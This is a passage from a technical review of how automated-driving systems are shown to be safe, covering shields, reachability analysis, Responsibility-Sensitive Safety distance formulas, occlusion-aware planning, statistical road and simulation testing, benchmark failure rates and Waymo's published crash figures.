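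In a model with finitely many states, software can find the largest invariant safe set by elimination. It starts with all crash-free states and removes any state where every action could lead out of the set under some disturbance. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove, with each pass accounting for one more future step.

A classical shield permits an action only if every possible next state, however unlikely, is in the safe set. If the drive starts inside the set, checking each action separately protects the whole drive, because each permitted action leaves the car in a safe state for the next check. The car that overtook two tractors exceeded its limit because two small permitted risks added up. A classical shield permits no risk at any step, so it doesn't need a record of past actions. It also doesn't need knowledge of the learned policy.

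Reachability analysis applies the same idea to continuous motion by calculating every position that a road user could reach. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and brake at up to 8 will be between 6 and 11 metres further on after one second, and between 6.25 and 24 metres after two. If the automated car's planned path stays clear of these growing regions and ends in a state where it can remain safe, no permitted behaviour can cause a collision.

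The condition has to hold at every state in the set, which is hard to ensure when a neural network defines the set. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports a test of a learned safety filter that overrides the controller when its inputs look unsafe. Only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe. According to the paper, such filters typically enforce the safety condition only at the states sampled in training. The paper's own method certifies the whole closed loop, but such calculations can be far too cautious. For one learned planner, the calculated reachable region grew without limit even though the actual paths stayed bounded.

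### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as a worst-case standard for ordinary traffic. RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as given, not taken, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

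The simplest formula gives the minimum distance between two cars in one lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rules allow for, at b_max. The rear car accelerates at a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at only b_min. With v_r and v_f as the speeds of the rear and front cars:

1. During the response time, the rear car travels v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
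2. It then needs a further (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) to stop.
3. The front car stops after v_f²/(2b_max).

The rear car must not stop beyond the point where the front car does, so the minimum distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if this is negative. Comparing the stopping points is enough because b_min is smaller than b_max. Once the rear car is the faster one, it stays faster until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

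Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second when the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It covers 15.25 metres while responding and 120.1 metres while braking from 31 metres per second. The front car stops in 56.25 metres. The minimum distance between them is therefore 79.1 metres, or about 2.6 seconds of driving at the initial speed.

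*ScenePilot* (2026) attributes the caution in this formula mainly to the response time and the weak braking it assumes for the rear car. In the example, a response time of zero would reduce the distance to 56.25 metres. Keeping the original response time but assuming that the rear car brakes at 8 metres per second squared would reduce it to 19.1 metres.

#### Why the rule protects the whole drive

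When the gap first falls below the minimum, the rear car must make the RSS "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than a for the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not set off while the gap is unsafe. The formula ensures that this response leads to either a safe gap or a stop without a collision. The same argument then applies to the next dangerous moment, so it covers a drive of any length. The invariant safe set also contains states with a shorter gap, provided the car is already responding properly.

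In traffic, the car works out the proper response to every other vehicle separately and obeys the strictest of the resulting limits on its acceleration. This works because the rules are designed never to conflict. A rule that made the car speed up whenever another vehicle approached fast from behind could conflict with the need to brake for the vehicle in front.

RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. Two cars side by side or in line are in danger only when both distances are too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that no collisions can occur if every road user follows all of RSS's rules.

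Proofs can contain mistakes. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrects a small error in the original derivation that an engineer had pointed out on LinkedIn. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) provides a stronger check. It uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the rule for cars in line prevents collisions, then translates the model into program code in a way that preserves the proof. After such work, an algebra error is one of the less likely reasons for the guarantee to fail.

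#### A promise about causing crashes

RSS guarantees that the car will not cause a crash, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it will not be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that a car could avoid being hemmed in by other drivers only by staying in the parking lot. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a reachability method that is limited in the same way, because it excludes any behaviour that would make the other driver solely responsible for an accident.

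The restriction matters for people outside the car. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red light beside a zebra crossing, and the car approaches on green. Under RSS, it may drive at normal speed, but it must brake if the pedestrian steps out while it can still stop. If the pedestrian steps out too late for that and is hit, the car has broken no rule and the guarantee has held. The collision still counts towards the crash rate, so an RSS proof puts no upper limit on that rate.

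"Cause" also has a technical meaning here, by which a road user is responsible if it did not respond properly. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that RSS does not model responsibility in the philosophical sense and so cannot settle who was responsible for a past event. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves describe a crash with no clearly responsible party. In their example, a car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stopped vehicle, and the car behind it hits the stopped vehicle despite having kept a proper distance.

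### Testing the assumptions

#### Braking and obedience

If the front car in the example brakes at 9 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops after 50 metres and the gap is 6.25 metres too short. In the worst case, the rear car hits the front car at about 7 metres per second (25 kilometres per hour). The rear car's braking matters even more. If worn tyres limited its braking to 3 metres per second squared, it would need a gap of 119 metres.

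Designers can choose more cautious limits, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that with an unlimited b_max, a car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. The gap in the example would then be 135 metres. They want regulators to set the limits, because the limits determine what every driver may assume about the others.

Some assumptions behind worst-case guarantees fail every day. Under RSS, a car with a green light may drive on as long as cross traffic can still stop. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports a year of data from a junction in North Bethesda, Maryland. Drivers on one approach ran the red light an average of 1.91 times between noon and 12:15, or about once every three signal changes. A car that follows RSS must still try to avoid someone who runs a red light, but the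 proof does not guarantee that it can.

Other guarantees rest on weaker assumptions about how other drivers behave. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) trained a policy to turn at junctions without signs, and blocked any action for which the predicted regions of two vehicles overlapped. They assume that other drivers follow a probability distribution and are not hostile. With m other vehicles and a margin of κ standard deviations, the probability that any of them leaves its predicted region is at most m/(2κ²). In their example κ is about 7.6, which gives 0.9% for one vehicle and 4.3% for five. This bound also assumes that errors in either direction are equally likely. Without that assumption, the bound for one vehicle nearly doubles. The policy had no collisions in their experiments, but the paper's "Safety guarantees" section gives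 only a loose probabilistic guarantee.

#### Correct perception

The RSS proof takes the positions and speeds of other vehicles as given. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a car following the rules could still cause a crash through a sensing error, a hardware fault or a software bug, and they want the probability of this to be below 10⁻⁹ per hour. They propose three sensing systems based on different technologies, with a majority vote on whether the situation is dangerous. Suppose each system misses a danger with probability at most p, and reports a false one with probability at most p. If two systems make the same kind of error together at most c times as often as they would if they were independent, the vote is wrong with probability at most

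6cp²

With p at 10⁻⁵ per hour and c at 1, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target, and engineers could test each system with around 100,000 hours of data instead of a billion. But c could be much higher. In the earlier example of low sun and heavy rain, joint failures were a thousand times as common as independence would imply, and with c at 1,000, the bound is 600 times the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues plausibly argue that cameras and radar fail for different reasons, since bad weather affects cameras and stray metal objects affect radar. However, ruling out a c of 1,000 by observation would take tens of millions of hours, because even at that value, two given systems would miss a danger together only about once in ten million hours.

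#### Hidden road users

A car also has to allow for road users its sensors can't detect. Under RSS, it must assume that any hidden spot may contain a vehicle moving at any speed, unless that vehicle would have to be behaving unreasonably, such as by driving far too fast. Without this exception, a car could never pull out past a building, because the building could always be hiding a vehicle fast enough to hit it.

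Shetty and colleagues argue that hidden traffic makes safety guarantees impossible for any car that cannot communicate with other vehicles or road infrastructure. In their main example, a car is turning left across oncoming traffic, and a queue of vehicles waiting to turn left from the opposite direction hides the lane it must cross. A roof-mounted laser scanner can see over ordinary cars, but not over a typical pickup truck.

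In the worst case, an oncoming car is just out of sight when the turn begins. Its driver can first see the turning car from 12 metres before the point where their paths cross. The driver reacts after ρ seconds and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so the turn is safe only if

v² ≤ 2 × 4 × (12 − vρ)

Even if the driver reacts very quickly, in 0.7 seconds, the speed v can be at most about 17 miles per hour. At 25 miles per hour, the driver would need 23.45 metres to stop. Shetty and colleagues also show that the turning car cannot prevent the collision with an evasive manoeuvre.

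They then ask whether the car could accept a small risk. They set the limit at 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ crashes per turn, their estimate for the San Francisco junction with the most crashes of this type. The car does not know how busy the hidden lane is, so it has to watch the part it can see. By their calculation, it would have to see no oncoming cars for 443 seconds before turning. A car with good traffic records for that junction could decide sooner, but their formula permits the turn only if oncoming cars arrive less than about once every 48 seconds, so at a busy junction the car would still have to wait.

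Their remedy is a roadside sensor that warns of approaching traffic. On a road with a 30-mile-per-hour limit and with a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react, the sensor would have to be 56 metres before the crossing point. *CoSafe* (2026) describes a safety layer for automated cars that share what they perceive. The layer's full cycle takes about 80 milliseconds on average when it intervenes, so computing time need not be an obstacle. But relying on connected cars means also assuming that the equipment is present, that messages arrive, and that nobody has tampered with them.

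Newer planners do offer guarantees without communication. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) cites three collisions in which a bus, delivery truck or other large vehicle blocked a Waymo car's view of a car or cyclist. Its planner keeps a set of all the states that hidden road users could be in. At each step, it uses reachability analysis to move the set forward in time, then removes the states in which the car would now see them. If the car has seen 30 metres of empty side road, for example, the planner can rule out anything arriving from closer than that. The planner optimises for the likely case, in which nobody appears, while keeping a safe response available in case somebody does.

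The guarantee covers hidden road users who obey the rules, and assumes perfect perception of everything in view. It does not refute Shetty and colleagues, because in the left turn they describe, oncoming cars at 25 miles per hour are obeying the rules, so a planner with this guarantee could not turn until it had a better view. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) likewise turns the reachable sets of imaginary "phantom" vehicles into speed limits for the car, much as Bansal and colleagues derived a safe speed from the distance at which detection is guaranteed.

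### The cost in caution

Cars travelling at 30 metres per second with gaps of 79 metres take up about 84 metres of lane each, so one lane carries roughly 1,280 of them an hour. With gaps of 45 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say is more than many drivers leave at this speed, it would carry about 2,160. The guarantee in the example would therefore reduce the road's capacity by about 40%. Most of this reduction comes from assuming that the rear car brakes only half as hard as the front one.

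According to *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026), automated cars already on the road keep shorter gaps than human drivers at medium and high speeds, which raises road capacity. In slow, congested traffic, where extra capacity is most needed, they keep longer gaps and so add none. Manufacturers chose these gaps, which may or may not be backed by a safety proof.

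In the drone simulations of Heck and colleagues, the classical shield blocked about four in five actions of a policy trained without regard to safety, which is a direct measure of how much a worst-case guarantee can restrict a policy. In driving, *HyPlan* (2025) compares several planners, and the cautious one gave the safest ride overall but took the longest to reach its destination. HyPlan has no worst-case guarantee, so this is evidence about caution in general.

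Caution can also stop traffic altogether. When CoSafe finds no safe combination of forward paths, it commands every car to stop. This turned many imminent collisions into deadlocks, in which the cars block one another. The cars cannot reverse, so some of them stay stuck, even though this outcome would fully satisfy a guarantee that covers only collisions.

Designers can make a worst-case planner less cautious by narrowing the range of behaviour it allows for in other drivers. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a planner that fits the reachable set to a nearby human's observed driving. It keeps a small margin beside a steady driver and slows down early beside an erratic one. In experiments with one-tenth-scale vehicles, the planner kept the car both safe and moving. However, the smaller set relies on the driver continuing to behave as before,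 so it may not cover a steady driver who swerves without warning.

Acting earlier sometimes makes the ride smoother. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares a shield with automatic emergency braking in simulated valet parking. In one illustrated case, the shield acted sooner and braked more gently.

### Whether a guarantee differs in kind from a probability

The strongest objection to worst-case guarantees is that they only move the probability somewhere else. If no crash can happen while the assumptions hold, then

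P(crash) = P(an assumption fails) × P(crash, given that an assumption has failed)

Both factors are above zero on a real road, so some risk remains. Even the RSS safety argument depends on a probability, the 10⁻⁹ target for sensing errors.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that argues for formal guarantees, includes the same arithmetic. If a model of the world is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. So the risk can build up over a drive, as it does with a small crash probability per decision.

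They reply that every method of making a system safe relies on assumptions about the world that may be wrong, and that a formal model makes these assumptions explicit. Engineers can then examine them one at a time. For example, they can measure a car's braking on wet and dry roads, and count how often drivers in recorded traffic brake harder than 8 metres per second squared. A neural network's crash probability also relies on assumptions, but they are implicit in the training data. If the probability is wrong, engineers may not be able to tell which assumption failed.

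This helps because hard braking is much more common than crashes, so its frequency takes far less data to estimate. The estimate also stays valid when the learned policy changes, unless the change affects how others drive. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around automated cars once they are used to them. A learned policy can gravitate towards actions just below a probability threshold, but a worst-case guarantee leaves it no risk to exploit as long as the assumptions hold. However, checking the assumptions gives failure rates only for those that someone thought to write down.

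#### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade three components of a guarantee separately: the model of the world, the safety specification (a statement of what counts as safe), and the verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification in the model.

| Component | Scale | A low level | A middle level | A high level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0–5 | 1: a learned black-box simulator | 3: causal models audited by human experts | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physics |
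| Specification | 0–7 | 1: human judges rely on their intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0–10 | 1: ad hoc tests | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure |

They consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. Test drives reach level 1, or level 2 if they are standardised. The RSS specification is at about level 3, and the KeYmaera X proof qualifies for level 9. The RSS world model is harder to place, because it combines well-established physics with limits on human behaviour that somebody has to choose. Level 9 includes both a proof that failure is impossible in the model and a proof that its probability is below some number, so the two guarantees rank equally on this scale.

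For automated driving, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a ranked set of rules for normal operation and a shorter list for a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions. While the car drives, monitors would check that the assumptions still hold and switch to the backup before those assumptions fail.

They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. A model can include its own uncertainty, and it can represent a person as a set of possible behaviours, all of which the proof must cover. They argue that if no model is good enough to establish that a system is safe, then probably no other method can ensure its safety either.

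This answer does not remove a difficulty that Shetty and colleagues had already raised. They concluded that the worst-case approach of RSS is not practical for hidden traffic, unpredictable drivers and people who break the rules. In their left-turn example, every assumption is explicit, but the car cannot turn if the permitted behaviours include those of ordinary oncoming cars. If those behaviours are excluded, the proof no longer covers the traffic on that road. Monitoring helps only with assumptions the car can check in advance. The car can detect a wet road and allow more distance, but it cannot measure how hard the driver in front will brake until the braking has begun.

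## Testing how often the finished system crashes

A worst-case proof covers only the dangers that its assumptions describe. A test of the complete car, with the learned policy, monitor and fallback running together, counts every crash, even those with causes nobody thought of. But measuring a small crash probability takes very many trials, and most published tests of driving policies are short.

### What a crash-free test rules out

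Suppose a car completes n test drives without a crash, and each drive independently has the same crash probability p. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high value of p makes a clean result unlikely, so the result is evidence against it. By the usual convention, testers rule out every value of p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies

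(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is therefore roughly 3/n, or 3% after 100 clean drives.

This means that a car with a crash probability above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test, not that p has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

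Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger policy drove at most nine clean laps in each condition. The bound for nine laps is 28%, so the policy might fail on more than one lap in four. This bound assumes that the laps are independent, but three laps of one track are much alike. If only the three test tracks count as separate trials, the bound rises to 63%.

Bouton and colleagues ran their constrained policies through 10,000 simulated left turns without a collision. At 95% confidence, this result rules out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000, whereas the safety probability they had computed from their traffic model was 0.9999, or one failure in 10,000. A policy that failed once in 10,000 turns on average would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a collision. Confirming the computed figure would take about 30,000 collision-free runs, and the researchers say that collisions may occur with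 more simulations. Even 30,000 runs would not test the traffic model's assumptions about other drivers.

Testers can also calculate a bound when crashes occur. For n drives, the bound is about 3/n with no crashes, 4.7/n with one crash, and 6.3/n with two.

### How many miles a fatality rate takes

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to road deaths, with each mile as one trial. In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

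The current figure is almost the same. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety agency, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which gives a requirement of 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99, which would raise the requirement to 303 million, because it takes more miles to show that a machine matches safer human drivers.

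Stricter targets take even longer to test. The indicative European criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would require 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 34 years for the same hundred cars. The target of 10⁻⁹ that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed would require 3 billion hours, or about 3,400 years.

A clean record is also the easiest case. If the car has the same death rate as human drivers, some deaths will occur during the test, and testers may want to estimate the rate itself. The number of deaths varies by chance by about its square root, so estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the 2013 rate, that is 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, if it really is. They required 80% power, which means that such a car would pass the test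 four times in five:

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no events in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

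Before its cars are in wide use, a developer can therefore learn a good deal about crashes and injuries from road testing, but very little about deaths. A low rate of minor crashes doesn't show that the death rate will be low, because a car could avoid most low-speed bumps and still have a rare fault that kills someone at high speed.

All of these distances assume that miles are independent and alike. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor doubts that assumption. As the car drives more miles without failure, the assessor's confidence rises at first, but the doubt eventually weakens it. One plausible reason is that a car whose failures come in clusters could also drive a very long way without failing if it had not yet met the conditions that trigger a cluster.

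### Evidence after a software update

The calculation also assumes that the same system drove every mile, but developers update their software many times in the years such a test takes. Retraining a policy to recognise pedestrians better at night might make it worse at noticing cyclists, and the old mileage would not show this. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says a reliability claim needs tests of the same software version. It adds that data from earlier versions of learned components is probably unusable for this, because nobody can explain the components well enough to say what has changed.

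But most updates leave much of the car's behaviour as it was, so starting again from zero after each one would waste evidence. Bayesian methods can reuse some of the old record. They start with a prior belief about the failure rate and update it as test results come in. When the data contain few or no deaths, the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete probability distribution for a new car's death rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore start from only a few beliefs that engineers can defend and assume the least favourable distribution that fits them. They call this conservative Bayesian inference.

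Suppose simulation and formal checks of a simple fallback make engineers 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. In the least favourable case, the other 10% lies just above the human rate, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. The car then drives 69 million miles without a death. A car just worse than a human driver has a 47% chance of doing this, and a car 100 times safer than a human driver has a 99% chance. The record is therefore 2.1 times as likely from the safer car, which raises the odds in its favour from 9:1 to 19:1, or 95% confidence.

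This is a quarter of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required, but the reduction comes entirely from the prior belief. If the engineers were only 10% confident at the start, they would need 476 million miles. An overconfident developer could therefore stop testing far too early. No number of miles without a death can support a death rate below the engineers' original target, since the prior belief contains no information about rates lower than that.

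After an update, the engineers also state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, the new version needs this many more clean miles to reach 95% confidence that it is no worse than a human driver:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
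| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt about the update adds 19 million miles to the required testing. With 80% confidence in the update, the new version needs more testing than the old one did. This seems paradoxical, but Zhao and colleagues explain that the 90% prior belief applies only to the old version, and engineers have only a weaker belief about the new version, that it is probably no worse. If they could repeat their checks and justify 90% confidence in the new version directly, they would need only 69 million miles and could ignore the old record.

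A change of surroundings raises the same problem. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, because fewer situations involve rain or darkness. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. They keep the software the same and leave combined changes to software and surroundings to future work.

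The old record must also be detailed enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor whose log records each error but not whether it was a missed failure or a false alarm. They find that even deliberately cautious use of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. With a more detailed log, if the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, we still cannot tell whether the braking was necessary without simulating what the learned policy would have done.

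### Reaching rare crashes in simulation

Simulation is cheaper than real driving and endangers nobody, but ordinary random simulation still needs an enormous number of runs to measure a small crash probability.

Importance sampling reduces this number. Testers make dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than on the road, and then give each crash a lower weight to compensate. If P₀(x) is the probability of situation x in normal traffic and Q(x) is its probability in the altered simulator, the estimate from N runs is

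p ≈ (1/N) × Σ P₀(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where the sum includes only the runs that end in a crash.

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one of every 1,000 encounters, and the tested car then crashes one time in 100. Assume for now that it never crashes otherwise, so its true crash probability is one in 100,000 per encounter. Ten thousand ordinary runs would include about ten cases of hard braking and probably no crash. In an altered simulator where the car ahead brakes hard in half of the runs, testers would see about 5,000 cases and 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

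50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00001

which is correct. Ordinary simulation would need 5 million runs to produce 50 crashes.

The method works this well only if the testers know which conditions are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes once in every 100,000 encounters without hard braking, perhaps because of a sensor fault. This doubles the true crash probability. The 5,000 runs without hard braking have only about a 5% chance of including such a crash, so the estimate will usually be half the true value. If one does occur, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to ten times the true value.

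The weights must also match real traffic. If drivers actually brake hard in one of every 200 encounters, the estimate is five times too low, however many runs the testers make. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of a field that uses the same technique, says that such estimates do not guarantee a system's performance, because the simulations may not cover every scenario.

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, were early in applying importance sampling to a complete learned driving system. They trained models of human drivers on recordings of US motorway traffic, and measured danger by the shortest time to collision in each run. An algorithm called the cross-entropy method decided which conditions to make more common:

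1. Simulate a batch of drives and find the most dangerous ones, typically the worst 1% to 20%.
2. Change the starting positions, speeds and driver behaviour so that similar drives become more likely.
3. Repeat with the new settings until dangerous drives are common, then weight the results as above.

This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation. The gain is far smaller than in the hard-braking example, probably because danger on a busy motorway depends on many conditions at once. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that the estimated probability is only as meaningful as the model of normal traffic.

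*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) applies the technique to errors in a safety proof. It starts with a set of states from which a following car should always be able to avoid the car in front. The calculation of that set assumes the following car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car could brake at only 3. The resulting collisions came from a small region near the edge of the set, which ordinary sampling would probably have missed. Taking ten times as many samples made the bound on the failure probability nearly ten times tighter with importance sampling, but only about three times tighter with ordinary sampling.

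Some methods look for failures without trying to measure how common they are. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequence of disturbances, such as sensor errors, that ends in a crash. Engineers can then fix the fault. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) extended this method. The share of crashes in such a search is not a crash rate, because the search is designed to produce crashes.

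### Re-simulating 250,000 logged miles

Testers can also base simulations on recordings of real traffic. In *Fractional Collisions*, Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025) used sensor recordings from 250,000 miles driven by test vehicles from Nuro, a developer of automated cars, to simulate how a new software release would have driven in the same situations.

In such a replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the new software brakes where the old software did not, the car behind may hit the automated car, although a real driver would have reacted. The researchers therefore identify the moment when a person could first have noticed the conflict. From then on, they replace the recorded movement with a range of human reactions, each with its own probability. They calculate whether each reaction leads to a collision and, if so, how severe it would be.

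In one example, a cyclist rides into the path of a car, and the modelled drivers have a 20% chance of a collision that causes injury, a 30% chance of one that only damages property, and a 50% chance of avoiding a collision. So the encounter counts as 0.2 injury collisions and 0.3 property-damage collisions. Adding up these fractions gives an expected number of collisions.

Over the 250,000 miles, the software started six conflicts with some risk of a collision. Together, these risks added up to an expected 0.4 injury collisions and 1.7 property-damage collisions. With only six conflicts, one more or one fewer could change these totals considerably. Other road users started 376 conflicts in the replay, and in 13 of them the software's expected outcome was more severe than the modelled human driver's.

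Roy-Singh and colleagues tested the method on 82 scenes reconstructed from a large study of human driving. It predicted 17.15 collisions, and 17 had occurred. The totals were close only because two errors nearly cancelled out. The method predicted 12.6 collisions in the scenes where 17 had occurred, and 4.6 in the scenes where there had been none. It also predicted about two collisions of the most severe kind, although none had occurred. On a second set of scenes, from dashboard cameras, it predicted 79 collisions where 131 had occurred. The researchers attribute this shortfall partly to the unusually high share of collisions in that set. The accuracy of the total therefore depends on the right mix of collisions and near misses.

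The software also replaced the human driver in 205 scenes from the two sets. It had 26 collisions, compared with 103 for the original drivers. Many of the scenes were in the data because a driver had crashed, which raised the original drivers' total. The modelled drivers are a fairer comparison. They had 68 expected collisions in the same scenes, and the software's total was 62% lower.

The results depend on how realistic the simulated reactions are. In conflicts with cyclists, the model seemed to overestimate the chance of injury because it assumed that the cyclist would not swerve. The replay can also make other vehicles seem more aggressive than they were, for example when a vehicle changes lanes into a space that the test car occupies in the simulation but did not occupy in the recording. The researchers accept some exaggeration because their main aim is to find faults. Their main reaction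 models could also underestimate risk because they assume an alert driver who is watching the road, so the researchers need separate models to estimate the risk from distracted drivers.

### Failure rates on current benchmarks

Benchmarks compare policies on a fixed set of simulated routes. Bench2Drive, the benchmark used in the SRP probe, has 220 routes covering 44 types of difficult situation. A route counts as a success if the car reaches its destination within the allotted time without breaking a traffic rule, according to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). Failures therefore include running a red light and getting stuck, as well as collisions.

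*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), published in November, lists the success rates of 17 learned policies. The table converts some of them into failures:

| Policy | Input | Failed routes out of 220 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | Cameras | 68 | 30.9% |
| SimLingo | Cameras | 72 | 32.7% |
| Drive-JEPA | Front camera | 139 | 63.2% |
| DriveTransformer | Cameras | 141 | 64.1% |
| PLUTO | True positions from the simulator | 141 | 64.1% |
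| UniAD | Cameras | 178 | 80.9% |
| VAD | Cameras | 182 | 82.7% |

HiP-AD, the best of the 17, failed on almost a third of the routes. It beat SimLingo by four routes, which could easily be due to chance. PLUTO failed on 141 routes even though it received the exact positions of all other road users, so better perception alone would not make these policies safe.

These figures are not crash rates for ordinary driving. Every route contains a difficult situation, and an ordinary trip may contain none.

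The test software can also distort the results. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) found that Bench2Drive's standard controller sometimes ignores the policy's steering and steers towards the next point on the route instead. In some types of situation, it did this in more than half the frames. The researchers turned this feature off and tested two policies on a subset of ten routes. UniAD's success rate fell from 30% to zero, while VAD's stayed at 30%. A program that ignored all sensor data and followed the route at 5 metres per second succeeded on 20%.

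With only ten routes, zero successes are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, by the same formula as for crash-free tests. But UniAD's driving score, which also gives credit for partly completed routes, fell from 53.4 to 19.8, so the controller had probably been doing much of its driving.

Other benchmarks use reconstructions of real streets instead of artificial towns. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes tests on three of them, AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey, which generate new camera images when the car leaves the recorded path. The scenes look more realistic, but in the AlpaSim tests the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

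Even a perfect score on Bench2Drive's 220 routes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.4%, if the routes were a random sample of similar situations. At that rate, a car that met one such situation a day could fail about five times a year.

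## What crash records of driverless fleets show

Driverless taxis have now covered enough miles on public roads for researchers to measure how often the more common kinds of crash happen. Almost all of the usable evidence comes from Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

In September 2026, Waymo published crash figures for 271.3 million driverless miles through the end of June. It reported 82% fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

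The headline doesn't state how many injury crashes Waymo had, but implies it. If 841 fewer crashes is an 82.1% reduction from the human total, that total is 1,024, which leaves 183 for Waymo. The published city rates also imply 183 crashes, with 52 in Phoenix, 55 in the San Francisco area, 58 in Los Angeles, 11 in Austin and 7 in Atlanta. Waymo's breakdown by crash type adds up to only 167, probably because it has no entry for head-on collisions.

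| Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation on Waymo's counts, and treat the human rate as known exactly.

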